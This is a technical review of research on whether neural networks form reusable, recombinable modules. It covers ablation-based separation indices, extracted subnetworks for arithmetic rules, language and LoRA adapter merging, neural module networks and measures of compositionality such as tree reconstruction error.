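For the main test, Saha and colleagues trained networks on 11 of the tasks from Yang and colleagues and compared two that should have little in common. One required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other required reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They first measured each unit's preference between the two tasks with a score from the 2019 work, (V_A − V_B)/(V_A + V_B), where V_A and V_B are the variances of the unit's activity in each task. They counted a unit as specialised if its score was above 0.5 or below −0.5, and found that 74% of softplus units and 30% of tanh units were specialised.

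| How the modules were chosen | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A trained permutation raised the tanh figure only to 0.08. The tanh network therefore separates the two tasks considerably, but ablating units would not reveal this. For softplus, the invertible map did slightly worse than the orthogonal one, although it can do everything an orthogonal map can. Training evidently doesn't always find the best map, so a low index may mean only that training missed a better one.

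Rotation was not enough for the motion and colour networks, which also used tanh. Across ten of these networks, permutations and rotations gave an index near zero, while invertible maps with 15 dimensions per block gave an average of 0.28.

### Information that a network may not use

The evidence from vision and language models is weaker because Saha and colleagues did not remove anything from the models during a task. Instead, they trained maps on sets of related examples. The vision map had to place stylised versions of the same photograph close together in a "content" block, and different photographs in the same style close together in a "style" block. They then tested whether an image's nearest neighbours in each block shared its content or style, respectively.

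With an invertible map in Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely to share its style as those in the content block. The ratio was 7 with an orthogonal map and 1.1 with a permutation. Neighbours in the content block were 5 times as likely to share the image's content as those in the style block. Most other vision models gave similar results, but ResNets showed little separation with any kind of map. In language models, orthogonal and invertible maps also separated grammar from meaning much better than permutations did.

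These results show that the information can be separated, but not that the models process it separately. For example, Saha and colleagues found a single direction of activity in the motion and colour networks that predicted the strength of the motion well (R² = 0.77), yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They suggest removing the content block from a vision model and checking whether the model can still judge textures but no longer recognise objects.

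### Could a trained map find separation anywhere?

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that unrestricted non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task, with 100% accuracy when they swapped activity between examples. Saha and colleagues use only linear maps, which rules out this extreme case.

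Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked in Llama-3.1-8B for the "carry" in two-digit addition. They found two dimensions in which swapping activity between problems changed the tens digit as a carry should. But removing these dimensions only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. The map had combined a direction that reflects whether there is a carry with an unrelated direction that changes the answer. Removing activity, as Saha and colleagues did in their recurrent networks, is therefore a useful check on results from swapping it. The check is not conclusive, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for the loss.

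Two of the controls in the appendix to the study by Saha and colleagues used the ten motion and colour networks, where the trained maps averaged 0.26 in this comparison. Random maps with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01. These controls show that flexibility alone is not enough to reach the trained maps' score, but they are fairly easy to pass, because a random map has not been trained to separate anything and shuffled answers contain nothing to learn. The researchers did not run these two controls on the networks trained on 11 tasks.

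A harder test is to train maps on real tasks that should share a computation. Saha and colleagues paired the task of reporting the stronger stimulus with each of two variants, one with a delay between the stimuli and one with additional stimuli to ignore. They report the highest index from all the settings they tried for the invertible map.

| Pair of tasks | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
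| Little in common | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Same comparison, with a delay | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Same comparison, with stimuli to ignore | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Vision models gave a similar result. The researchers found no double dissociation when they tried to separate an image's exact content from the digit it showed, which the content determines. Their controls did not include vision or language models with random weights, so the results don't show how much of the separation in the trained vision and language models came from training.

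The low scores are consistent with both tasks in each pair using the same comparison, but they do not establish reuse. If the task with a delay needs everything the simpler task needs plus a memory, any damage that impairs the simpler task should impair both, and the index will be near zero. The index would also be near zero if the search missed a real separation. A network with a separate copy of the same operation for each task could produce a high index, since removing one copy would spare the other.

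Modules can have a high index and still depend on other parts of the network. In the motion and colour networks, removing the third block, which belongs to neither function, lowered accuracy on both from 87% to about 72%.

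## Taking parts out and recombining them

Ablation and masking test a part in its original place in the network. A more direct test of reuse is to take the part out, connect it to other parts in a new way and see whether it still does its job. Training the parts further makes this test much weaker, because the training could supply whatever they lacked.

### Two routes to a(a + b)

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, by Shi, Ouyang and Qian, reports such a test on networks that learned five rules at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The inputs a and b are seven-digit binary numbers, from 0 to 127. Each rule has its own seven output units, which give the last seven binary digits of the answer, so the arithmetic wraps around at 128. The networks have three hidden layers of 300 units.

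As mentioned earlier, the researchers find the part for each rule by silencing one weight at a time. The score of weight q for rule r is

S(r, q) = E ‖f(r) − f₋q(r)‖²

Here f(r) is the network's output for rule r, f₋q(r) is that output with weight q removed, and E is the average over many inputs. For each rule, the method keeps the top-scoring quarter of the weights in every weight matrix, except any that score practically zero, and sets the rest to zero. The paper calls the remaining subnetwork a functional token.

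Training included an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss. This pushes small weights towards zero as hard as large ones, so weights that contribute little almost disappear. The smallest token for a(a + b) contained only about 1% of the network's weights. An L2 penalty, which adds the squares of the weights instead, hardly affects small weights, and it produced larger tokens that performed their rules less accurately.

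A score called M measures specialisation. If p(r) is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule r, the weight's own score is

z = (Σ p(r)² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

and M is the average of z, with important weights counting for more. A weight that matters equally to all five rules scores 0, one that matters equally to two rules scores 0.375, and one that matters to a single rule scores 1. In the deepest hidden layer, the median M was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with an L1 penalty of strength 5, about what a weight would score with 95% of its importance in one rule and 5% in another. Doubling the penalty brought no further increase, and the first hidden layer remained much less specialised.

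Like the earlier scores for routing, M can count against reuse, because a multiplier shared by ab and a(a + b) would matter to two rules. Specialisation may also be easiest in the deepest layer, because that layer feeds separate output units for each rule.

The recombination test is more informative about reuse. Shi and colleagues rebuilt a(a + b) from tokens for simpler rules in two ways. In the example here, a = 5 and b = 125.

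- In the sequential route, the addition token receives 5 and 125 and should return 2, because 130 wraps around. The researchers round its outputs to zeros and ones and pass them, together with 5, to the multiplication token, which should return 10.
- In the parallel route, the squaring token should return 25 and the multiplication token 113, because 625 wraps around. The addition token receives both and should return 10, because 138 wraps around.

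The researchers divided each route's share of correct binary digits by the full network's share on the same rule. With penalties of strength 5 and 10, both routes were at least as accurate as the full network. The sequential route was slightly more accurate than the other at all four reported strengths, including zero. Recombination still worked without a penalty but needed much larger tokens.

These accuracies count single digits, so they are higher than whole-answer accuracies would be. Always answering 0 would get about 57% of the digits of a(a + b) right, and the weakest full network got 78%. Matching the full network therefore does not always mean doing the arithmetic reliably.

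Success by both routes does not show which one the network itself uses, if either. The experimenters connected the parts themselves, choosing which output went to which input and rounding the signal in between to clean it up. They also ran complete copies of the network in sequence, each with its own mask, so a number passed through six hidden layers instead of three. The extra depth may be one reason the routes could beat the full network.

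The tokens were also unusually easy to connect. They exchanged numbers in the same format as the task's inputs and outputs, and because results wrap around at 128, every intermediate result is a valid input. Two networks trained separately on addition and multiplication could be joined in the same way. The experiment is good evidence that the tokens work without the rest of the weights and can take each other's outputs as inputs, but it does not test whether parts inside the network share a common representation.

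The rebuilt function was not new either, since the network had trained on a(a + b) along with the other rules. A stricter test would be to use the networks' tokens to build b(a + b), which belongs to the same family of tasks but which these networks did not learn.

### Adapters for languages and tasks

A part that emerges by chance in one network may not work with anything else. Mendez and Eaton (2022) argue in their survey, *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks*, that learning a single task does not generally produce reusable components, because data are limited and nobody knows what future components will have to be compatible with. An alternative is to train modules from the start to be interchangeable.

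Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-X*, did this for languages, using adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a large model whose own weights stay frozen. An adapter compresses the activity h to fewer dimensions, applies a non-linear function, expands the result again and adds it to the signal r that bypasses the adapter:

output = U × ReLU(D × h) + r

A language adapter learns from unlabelled text by predicting hidden words. A task adapter sits on top of it and learns from labelled examples. To recognise names in Quechua, for example, the researchers train a task adapter on English examples with the English adapter in place, then replace the English adapter with the Quechua one. As in the earlier example of parsing Guaraní, the task adapter and the Quechua adapter have never trained together.

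The language adapters seemed to help. In the results for English, a version with only task adapters had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false names) of 44.5, and adding language adapters raised it to 52.3. But the underlying model, XLM-R, had already learned 100 languages, so success with a new combination does not prove that the swapped module supplied the knowledge of the language.

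Kunz and Holmström (2024), in *The Impact of Language Adapters in Cross-Lingual Transfer for NLU*, tested this on XLM-R and another multilingual model, mBERT. They used three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and choosing the more plausible cause or effect. They tried swapping in the target language's adapter, keeping the one used in training, removing it after training, and never using one. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks and languages.

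| Language adapter | XLM-R | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped for the target language's | 72.6% | 62.7% |
| Training language's adapter kept | 70.2% | 64.8% |
| Removed after training | 71.0% | 59.8% |
| Never used | 72.6% | 64.9% |

On average, the swap did no better than having no language adapters, but results varied widely by language. When XLM-R had learned sentence inference in English, its accuracy on Swahili was 65.2% with the Swahili adapter and 59.0% with the English one. For mBERT on Arabic, accuracy was 38.7% with the Arabic adapter, close to the 33% or so expected from guessing, and 62.7% with the English one. The Arabic adapter evidently did not fit a task adapter trained with the English adapter, although the two language adapters had the same design.

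### Do combined adapters give new abilities?

Most recent work uses low-rank adapters, or LoRA, which change the model's weights instead of adding layers. The adapted weights are

W′ = W + sBA

where W is a frozen weight matrix, s is a scaling factor, and B and A are a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the inner dimension is 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers and W has 16.8 million. Anyone can combine two adapters by adding their changes to the same W, without deciding which should feed the other.

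Merging is therefore looser than composition, and adapters can interfere with each other because they all act on every input. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) proposes a one-way connection to limit this interference. A new adapter can use the input directions that older ones respond to, but cannot change their outputs.

Merging often works when one adapter supplies a language and the other a task. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, fine-tuned separate versions of a model for mathematics and for a target language, then combined layers from each into a single model. Across three languages and four models, this was the most consistently successful of the modular methods they tried, none of which used mathematics data in the target language. They also confirmed that the weights that matter most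 for mathematics hardly overlap with those that matter most for languages, which may be why the two merge well.

*Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) found that averaging a task adapter with one trained to align languages helped about as much as training for both goals together. The best way to merge may depend on the task. In *DeltaMerge-LowRes* (2026), a rule that resolves conflicts between the two sets of changes did much better than simply adding them in summarisation, but only slightly better in classification.

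In these cases the original model could already handle some of both the language and the task. *Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested combining false facts, which the model could not have learned earlier. One adapter learned who is married to whom, and another learned where each spouse lives. The combined model then had to say where a person's spouse lives. Six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters got between 1% and 9% right, even when prompted to reason step by step.

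Adding a third adapter that had directly learned the two-step answers raised accuracy, especially in larger models. With this adapter, the model could retrieve the answer without combining any facts.

The researchers then added examples about invented people to both adapters' training data. The table shows how these examples affected accuracy on the original question.

| Extra training examples | Accuracy across the six models |
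|---|---|
| None | 1–9% |
| Single facts and two-step questions, with reasoning written out | 74–95% |
| The same, without the reasoning | 1–12% |
| With the reasoning, but only in the marriage adapter | 9–13% |
| With the reasoning, but only in the residence adapter | 11–35% |
| Reasoning that pairs each adapter's relation with an unrelated one | 43–92% |

Chen and colleagues seem to overstate their result slightly when they conclude that combining adapters is ineffective unless the training data already represent the new task. In the successful cases, the extra examples contained none of the facts needed for the test, so the model did combine facts from two adapters. But the adapters had to learn the procedure for combining them in advance. Writing out the reasoning probably helps because the spouse's name then appears in the text, where the residence adapter can use it. The text is the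 interface between the two adapters, much as the rounded digits were the interface for a(a + b).

Their mathematical argument shows how addition fails without such a step. In a one-layer model, an adapter that changes a single fact stores a pattern for the question along with the new answer. A two-step question partly matches the patterns of both adapters, so the output mixes their answers. The model never looks up the spouse's home, because it never produces the spouse's name to use as an input. Real language models have many layers and could in principle do the second step in a later layer, so the experiments are the better evidence.

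Averaging adapters also worked badly in a test with school mathematics. The researchers trained one adapter on word problems and another on versions with one added clause, then tested the average of the two on versions with two added clauses. A general model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 5% to 10%, but two models specialised in mathematics fell from 47% to 24% and from 68% to 34%. The researchers suspect that the adapters suppressed the specialised models' tendency to calculate with code.

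In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 publicly shared adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and tried to use them for 62 tasks, with 100 labelled examples of each. In their own method, they chose the 30 adapters that did best on the examples and tuned how strongly each one counted in every part of the model. They also trained an adapter from scratch on the same 100 examples.

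| Model | Average accuracy on 62 tasks |
|---|---|
| Original model | 46.7% |
| New adapter alone | 65.7% |
| 30 public adapters | 65.2% |
| 30 public adapters and the new one | 67.5% |
| 30 adapters with random values and the new one | 67.2% |

The last row of the table shows that adapters filled with random numbers helped a new adapter nearly as much as public ones, which added almost two percentage points. The gain therefore probably comes from the tuning, which may act as a form of regularisation, and not from anything the public adapters had learned.

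Liu and colleagues did find real transfer when they replaced the public adapters with ones they had trained themselves on the other 61 tasks, but the benefit came from a few closely related tasks. As they excluded the most useful adapters, the gain shrank to that of random adapters. This looks more like retrieving a related ability than building a new one.

*LatentSkill* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a much smaller test, 31 episodes of a simulated household task. An adapter for the task succeeded in 21 episodes. Merging it directly with an adapter for picking up objects reduced this to 20, while matching the parts of the two adapters and including their common parts only once raised it to 25. The original adapter could already do the task fairly well, so the experiment did not test a new ability.

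### Specifying the interface before training

If parts fail to fit because they use different codes, developers could agree on a code before training. *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) proposes public specifications for this. Each specification defines where one network hands over to another, what the transmitted numbers (a "packet") mean, and what the receiving network must be able to do with them. Developers can then train components without access to each other's networks.

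The clearest experiment used eight Transformers with 2,816 parameters each. Each had to find the value for a given key and pass information between its two halves as a packet of four numbers. Four networks trained only on this task. The other four also learned to encode the value in the packet according to a shared scheme. All eight solved their task with 100% accuracy.

Bagheri then put packets from one network into another without retraining. Networks with the shared scheme still got every answer right, while those trained only on the task got 35.65% right. Good performance on a task therefore does not guarantee that parts from different networks work together. Each group had only 12 pairings, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 28 to 100 percentage points. The networks with the shared scheme also received extra supervision about the packet's meaning.

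In a related experiment, the agreed meaning mattered more than the exact code. Without supervision of meaning, no exchange succeeded, even though the packets stayed the same size. Rotating every network's code in the same way did no harm.

Bagheri designed a task in which the sender could not know the answer, so the receiving network could not simply read it from the packet. The sender computes m = (s + r₁) mod 4, the remainder when s + r₁ is divided by 4, and transmits m. The receiver then gets a new number, r₂, and must compute (m + r₂) mod 4. On a scale where 0 is the receiver's performance with corrupted information and 1 is its performance with its own intact packet, packets from other networks averaged 0.84 across 2,450 pairings, and corrupted packets averaged 0.05. This is composition in the full sense, because the receiver performs a step on a result that another network produced.

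Parts from different networks worked together only on what the specification covered. In another task, packets had to carry four facts, but the shared scheme defined a code for only three. Networks read those three correctly from other networks' packets 95% of the time, but the fourth only 26% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Each network could read the fourth fact almost perfectly from its own packets, so the packets did contain it, in a code specific to that network.

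The protocol avoids incompatible parts by requiring someone to know in advance what the intermediate results should mean. These meanings were easy to define for remainders and key-value pairs, but Bagheri describes defining them for large pretrained models as an open challenge.

### What to fix before the test

A fair recombination test must first specify the interface: where each part begins and ends, what passes between parts, and how it is rounded or converted. Copying a location from one network to another is not enough. When Bagheri reused a handover point from a two-block Transformer in a four-block one, even sending a network's own packets back to it recovered only 0.69 of its performance on average. Choosing the point with the same role in the computation restored the performance.

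The inputs also have to be ones the parts will receive in use. In one set of networks that exchanged their natural packets perfectly, idealised packets with the same intended meaning gave only 93.75% accuracy. If the experimenters choose the handover point or conversion after seeing the results, they may fit the interface to the parts.

Retraining also needs a limit, and tuning the connections counts as retraining. In their main method, Liu and colleagues left the public adapters unchanged, but they set a separate strength for each adapter in every weight matrix it could affect, thousands of numbers in total. The random adapters show how much such tuning can achieve by itself. A trained connector between two networks, like a trained mask, might perform part of the computation that the experimenters attribute to the parts. The safest design allows no training after extraction, as in the test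 with a(a + b). If some training is necessary, repeating it with random or unrelated parts gives a baseline.

The last requirement is a comparison with a part trained from scratch on the same data. Public adapters raised Llama's accuracy from 46.7% to 65.2%, but a new adapter reached 65.7%. Shi and colleagues compared their two routes with the full network that supplied the tokens, which is a lower standard. In a separate, shorter experiment with the same five rules, networks trained on one rule each got 86.8% of the digits right on average, while a network trained on all five got 76.4%. Tokens extracted from the network trained on all five rules retained about 95% of its accuracy. Training the five separate networks took almost five times as much computation in total, so reusing parts could still be worthwhile when computation is scarce.

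## Compositional behaviour as evidence about internal parts

Examining a network's internal parts is laborious, so researchers more often test only its behaviour on new combinations of familiar elements. If the network gets these right, they may conclude that it learned the elements separately and can recombine them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn started this line of argument in 1988 by describing human thought as systematic. For example, any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They argued that the neural networks of their time lacked this property. In 2018, Lake and Baroni tested newer networks on the SCAN commands mentioned earlier. As Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) recount in *Systematic Generalization*, networks that had learned "jump", "run twice" and "walk twice" failed badly on "jump twice".

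As with the masks trained on SCAN, a failure could mean that the network has no routine for "twice" or that it cannot apply its routine to "jump". Networks with built-in modules help distinguish these explanations because the experimenters control how the parts connect.

### A network assembled for each question

In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) introduced a system that answers questions about images by assembling a new network for each question from a shared stock of modules. Mendez and Eaton call this kind of design functional composition. Most modules exchange heat maps that mark regions of the image.

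To answer "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the system first uses a grammatical parser to select modules and determine how to connect them. The assembled network then works in four steps.

1. One "attend" module marks the red shapes, and another marks the circles.
2. A "re-attend" module for "above" shifts the map of circles upwards, so that it marks the regions above them.
3. A "combine" module for "and" keeps only the places that both maps mark.
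4. A "measure" module answers yes if anything is left.

"Is there a red circle?" would use the same two attend modules without the shift, so the design guarantees that the network reuses weights, though not what the modules do. The module for "red" learns to find red things because the network uses it for every question about them and the whole system is trained on correct answers.

Andreas and colleagues tested the system on 244 yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes. It answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 65.3% for a conventional network and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. In another test, they trained the system without any questions that needed six modules. It still got 89.7% of those questions right, compared with 85.2% when it had trained on them.

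Questions about photographs were harder. The modules alone scored 42.7%, well below a conventional network's 53.7%, and adding a recurrent network that processed the whole question raised the score to 54.8%. One problem was that the parser discarded some grammatical details and often parsed complicated questions incorrectly. A system can therefore have recombinable modules and still do badly because another component connects them wrongly.

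### The same modules in two arrangements

Bahdanau and colleagues studied the connections directly with a dataset called SQOOP. Each image contains five letters or digits, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. Both characters are always present, so the network has to compare their positions.

There are 36 characters and 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions pair each first character with only one second character, so the networks train on 144 questions and have to answer the other 4,896.

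The modular networks use three modules, one for each character and one for the relation. In a "tree", the two character modules each receive the image, and the relation module receives both outputs. In a "chain", the first character module passes its output to the second, which passes its own output to the relation module.

On the hardest version, trees were almost perfect and chains did barely better than guessing, although chains could learn the task easily when training included every question. FiLM and MAC, two general-purpose designs for visual reasoning, got 34.7% and 13.7% of the new questions wrong. A chain did about as well as FiLM and MAC when every module in it had direct access to the image.

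The most informative result came from networks that could learn whether to arrange their modules as a tree or a chain. Some started with equal chances of each and never settled on either. Bahdanau and colleagues then ran the same trained modules in both arrangements. The modules answered about 99% of new questions correctly as a tree and 60% as a chain. Because the weights were identical, only the connections can explain the difference. A researcher who had tested only the chain might have concluded that the modules had learned nothing general.

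Training did not reliably produce the better arrangement. On the hardest version, networks that started with a 10% chance of a tree stayed close to a chain and got 32% or 48% of new questions wrong, depending on the type of module.

In another variant, the researchers fixed the tree but let each module learn which words of the question to attend to. The table compares this variant's errors on new questions with MAC's.

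| Partners per character in training | MAC | Tree with learned attention to words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 27.2% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| 18 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

These averages hide large differences between runs. With two partners, nine of the ten trees were almost perfect and the other got 26% wrong.

Bahdanau and colleagues compared the runs internally using a score, κ, for how well a network separates the two characters. For each character, they found the module that attended to it most, leaving out any attention to the relation word. κ is the smaller of the two attention values. It is 1 if each character has a module to itself and 0 if one of the characters gets no attention from any module.

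With one partner per character, the networks that generalised well had high κ. The same was true of MAC, which has no preassigned modules. In the three of 15 MAC runs that got only about 0.5% of new questions wrong, separate units attended to the two characters. With two partners per character, many trees generalised well even though their κ was only about 0.6. Generalising well was therefore good evidence of an internal division only when the training data were very narrow.

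### How finely to divide the work

In these experiments, the designers chose each module's role in advance. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) asked how specific those roles should be. Their networks have an image encoder that extracts visual features, a middle stage that carries out the steps of the question, and a classifier that gives the answer. Each stage can use one module for everything, one for each group of subtasks (such as all colours), or one for each subtask (such as detecting red).

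The main dataset contains handwritten digits that vary in category, colour, size and lighting. Training includes only some of the 450 combinations. All the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. Networks with an encoder for each group did best, and networks with one module for everything at every stage did worst, in some cases by about 15 percentage points. Dividing only the later stages into groups helped less than dividing only the encoder.

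The finest division into modules did worse than grouping, perhaps because separate modules for red and green must each learn to ignore shape and lighting. A shortage of examples was probably not the cause, since ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not help.

D'Amario and colleagues then modified Vector-NMN, the best module network at the time, for a dataset of three-dimensional scenes in which cubes and cylinders have different colours in testing than in training.

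| Accuracy | One encoder | An encoder for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| New combinations | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| New combinations, naming a shape | 40% | 52% |
| New combinations, naming a colour | 60% | 67% |
| New combinations, judging whether shapes match | 89% | 79% |

Grouping the encoders clearly helped overall, but it lowered accuracy on familiar combinations and on one kind of question about shape. The networks also received the correct arrangement of modules for every question. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* states in its appendix that this rules out a direct comparison with FiLM and MAC, which receive only the question.

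The appendix also describes a version of SQOOP in which images contained only the two characters in the question, so the training images were less varied. Module networks did worse on this version, with accuracy falling from almost 100% to between 84% and 89%. MAC also did worse, but FiLM did better than on the original. Which of two tests is harder can therefore depend on the network.

### A Gaussian from two parabolas

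These studies mostly judged modules by the answers they led to. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* includes a task simple enough to check what each module computes. The networks had to learn a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped function of two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²))

One network processed x₁ and x₂ in separate modules before combining the results. Two others mixed the inputs starting in the first layer. All three were trained on points inside a circle of radius 1 where both inputs had the same sign, and tested on points where the signs differed. Training covered the full range of each input, so only the combinations were new.

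The modular network's error on the new points almost matched its error on the training points, while the other two networks did much worse on the new points. Its modules had learned the expected parabolas, but with an arbitrary shift and scale. For example, the modules could output 3x₁² + 1 and 3x₂² − 2. Their sum is 3(x₁² + x₂²) − 1, and later layers can easily recover x₁² + x₂² from it. Anyone checking a module against an expected function has to allow for such differences.

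Two or three of every 20 modular networks learned something else. In a simplified version of their solution, each module outputs x² for positive inputs and −x² for negative ones, and the later layers ignore the sign of the total. This gives the correct answer whenever the inputs have the same sign. But at (0.6, −0.6) the two outputs cancel, so the network returns exp(0) = 1 instead of exp(−1.44) ≈ 0.24. The network has separate modules and fits the training data perfectly, but it fails on new combinations.

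A network's accuracy also may not show which of its parts compute a function. In a related task with four functions, modules with two or more layers usually computed the functions themselves. When the modules had only one layer, the shared layers after them sometimes did part of the computation. Accuracy did not distinguish the two cases, because the networks learned the task in both.

### Can the parts rebuild the whole?

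Another approach is to look for composition in a network's internal codes, such as its activations. Andreas (2019) proposed a score for this, tree reconstruction error (TRE), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*. The researcher must already know how each input divides into parts, and must choose a way of combining codes and a measure of distance. An algorithm then searches for the codes for the parts that best reproduce the network's codes for the whole inputs:

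TRE = (1/n) × Σᵢ δ(f(xᵢ), f̂(dᵢ))

Here f(xᵢ) is the network's code for input i, dᵢ is the input's division into parts, f̂(dᵢ) is the code rebuilt from those parts, and δ is the distance between the two codes. A score of zero means the codes match exactly. For inputs with nested parts, the code is rebuilt step by step, following a tree.

Suppose a network represents each of four coloured shapes by one number, and the researcher chooses addition. The table shows two possible networks.

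| Input | Code in network 1 | Rebuilt by addition | Code in network 2 | Rebuilt by addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red square | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue circle | 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue square | 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 | 0.5 |

For network 1, setting red to 2, blue to 4, circle to 1 and square to 2 reproduces every code, so TRE is 0. Network 2 follows an exclusive-or rule, so its code is 1 for a red square or a blue circle and 0 otherwise. Setting every part to 0.25 gives 0.5 for all four inputs, so each result is off by 0.5 and TRE is 0.5.

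No other values for the parts do better. When the parts' values are added, red circle and blue square must have the same total as red square and blue circle, because both pairs contain the same four parts. The actual totals are 0 and 2, so the four errors must add up to at least 2.

The score depends on the chosen operation. If the researcher chooses exclusive-or instead, with 0 for red and circle and 1 for blue and square, network 2 gets a perfect score. Andreas shows that some operation always gives a perfect score if every input has its own division into parts, so the researcher has to restrict the choice of operation in advance. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) groups TRE with other measures that test whether a code is roughly a sum of its parts, and notes that real codes might combine parts in non-linear ways.

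TRE measures how compositional a network's representations are, without measuring how the network produces them. A lookup table that stores the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6 would have zero error, although it performs no addition. A network with separate modules for colour and shape that feed into an exclusive-or would have an error of 0.5, even though its parts are separate.

A low TRE doesn't guarantee good performance either. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to communicate about objects and kept a third of the possible combinations for testing. Pairs whose messages had a lower TRE showed a smaller drop in performance on new combinations (r = 0.50), but they also did worse overall (r = 0.57). One reason is that a network can get a low TRE by always sending the same message, which communicates nothing. Some pairs with very different TREs also generalised about equally well, such as one with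 a TRE of 4.30 and a test reward of 0.61 and another with 2.96 and 0.59.

### Composition as compression

TRE requires someone to specify the parts. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* by defining the parts through compression. The Kolmogorov complexity K(Z) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Z, which here is a table of a network's activations for many inputs. They assume that this program describes each input with a "sentence" of symbols, W, and then uses a function to turn the sentences into activations. Compositionality is

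C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

where K(Z|W) is the length of the program when the sentences are already given. It includes the function and any corrections for its errors. The score is high when the activations are complex but a short function can produce them from the symbols.

Suppose each sentence has four symbols drawn from a set of ten. If the activations for different sentences have nothing in common, the function needs a table with 10⁴ = 10,000 entries. If each symbol always contributes the same pattern, the function needs only ten entries and a rule for joining them.

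A function with reusable modules has a short program, because the program defines each module only once. This definition thus rewards reuse, even though reuse can worsen scores based on connections. But these modules belong to the shortest program, which may differ from the network. C(Z) is the same for two networks that produce the same activations in the layer under study, even if one uses a single multiplier and the other uses two.

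No algorithm can compute C(Z) exactly in general. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated it for artificial data they had generated with known programs, but did not try to estimate it for trained networks. They also estimated a version in which the sentences are given. Two networks that learned to communicate in the ordinary way got the lowest possible score, 1, which means their messages were arbitrary labels. The score was higher when the researchers periodically reset the networks and retrained them on the previous generation's messages, a procedure that favours languages that are easy to learn.

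A later definition by some of the same researchers measures something different. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, compare the best compressed description of a whole with those of its parts. For example, suppose the same block of code appears once in each half of a program. Turning it into a function saves nothing in either half, but it shortens the whole program. The measure is the amount of new structure needed to describe the whole:

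C = K(m | m₁, m₂)

Here m is the best model of the whole, and m₁ and m₂ are the best models of its two parts. Each model is much like a library of functions. C is close to zero if the parts are unrelated. It is also close to zero if the second part only uses functions that the first already needed, so reuse alone does not count as new compositional structure. The experiments use strings and images, so they are not yet evidence about modules in trained networks.

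### New combinations and language models

Researchers cannot rewire most language models the way Bahdanau and colleagues rewired their modules. Success on new combinations is also harder to interpret when training data are broad. In SQOOP with 18 partners per character, training covered about half of all pairs, and MAC got only 0.5% of the rest wrong. Each new pair resembles many familiar ones, so a network may answer correctly with less internal division. Language models train on so much text that it is often unclear which combinations are new to them.

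Training methods can matter as much as architecture. *Disassociating performance from compositional feature learning* (2025) describes later work in which Lake and Baroni trained an attention-based model on many automatically generated language tasks. The model could then learn new tasks from a few examples in its input. It did not need separate built-in modules for the words or rules, although training may have produced something similar inside it.

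Recent failures are equally hard to interpret. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) tested two models on simulated web tasks that combined three to eight familiar components, with 100 tasks of each size.

| Model | Three components | Eight components | Eight, with the paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 19% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 46% | 88% |

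Some decline is inevitable because longer tasks offer more chances to fail. If every component had the same independent chance of success, the two models' results for three components would imply success rates of about 65% and 92% for eight. The actual rates were far lower, so combining components seems to cause difficulty. But both models could usually handle the components in smaller tasks, and the proposed method recovered much of the loss, so the models probably had most of the necessary skills and failed to coordinate them. Both models are small and date from 2025 and 2024, so the results may not apply to the strongest current ones.

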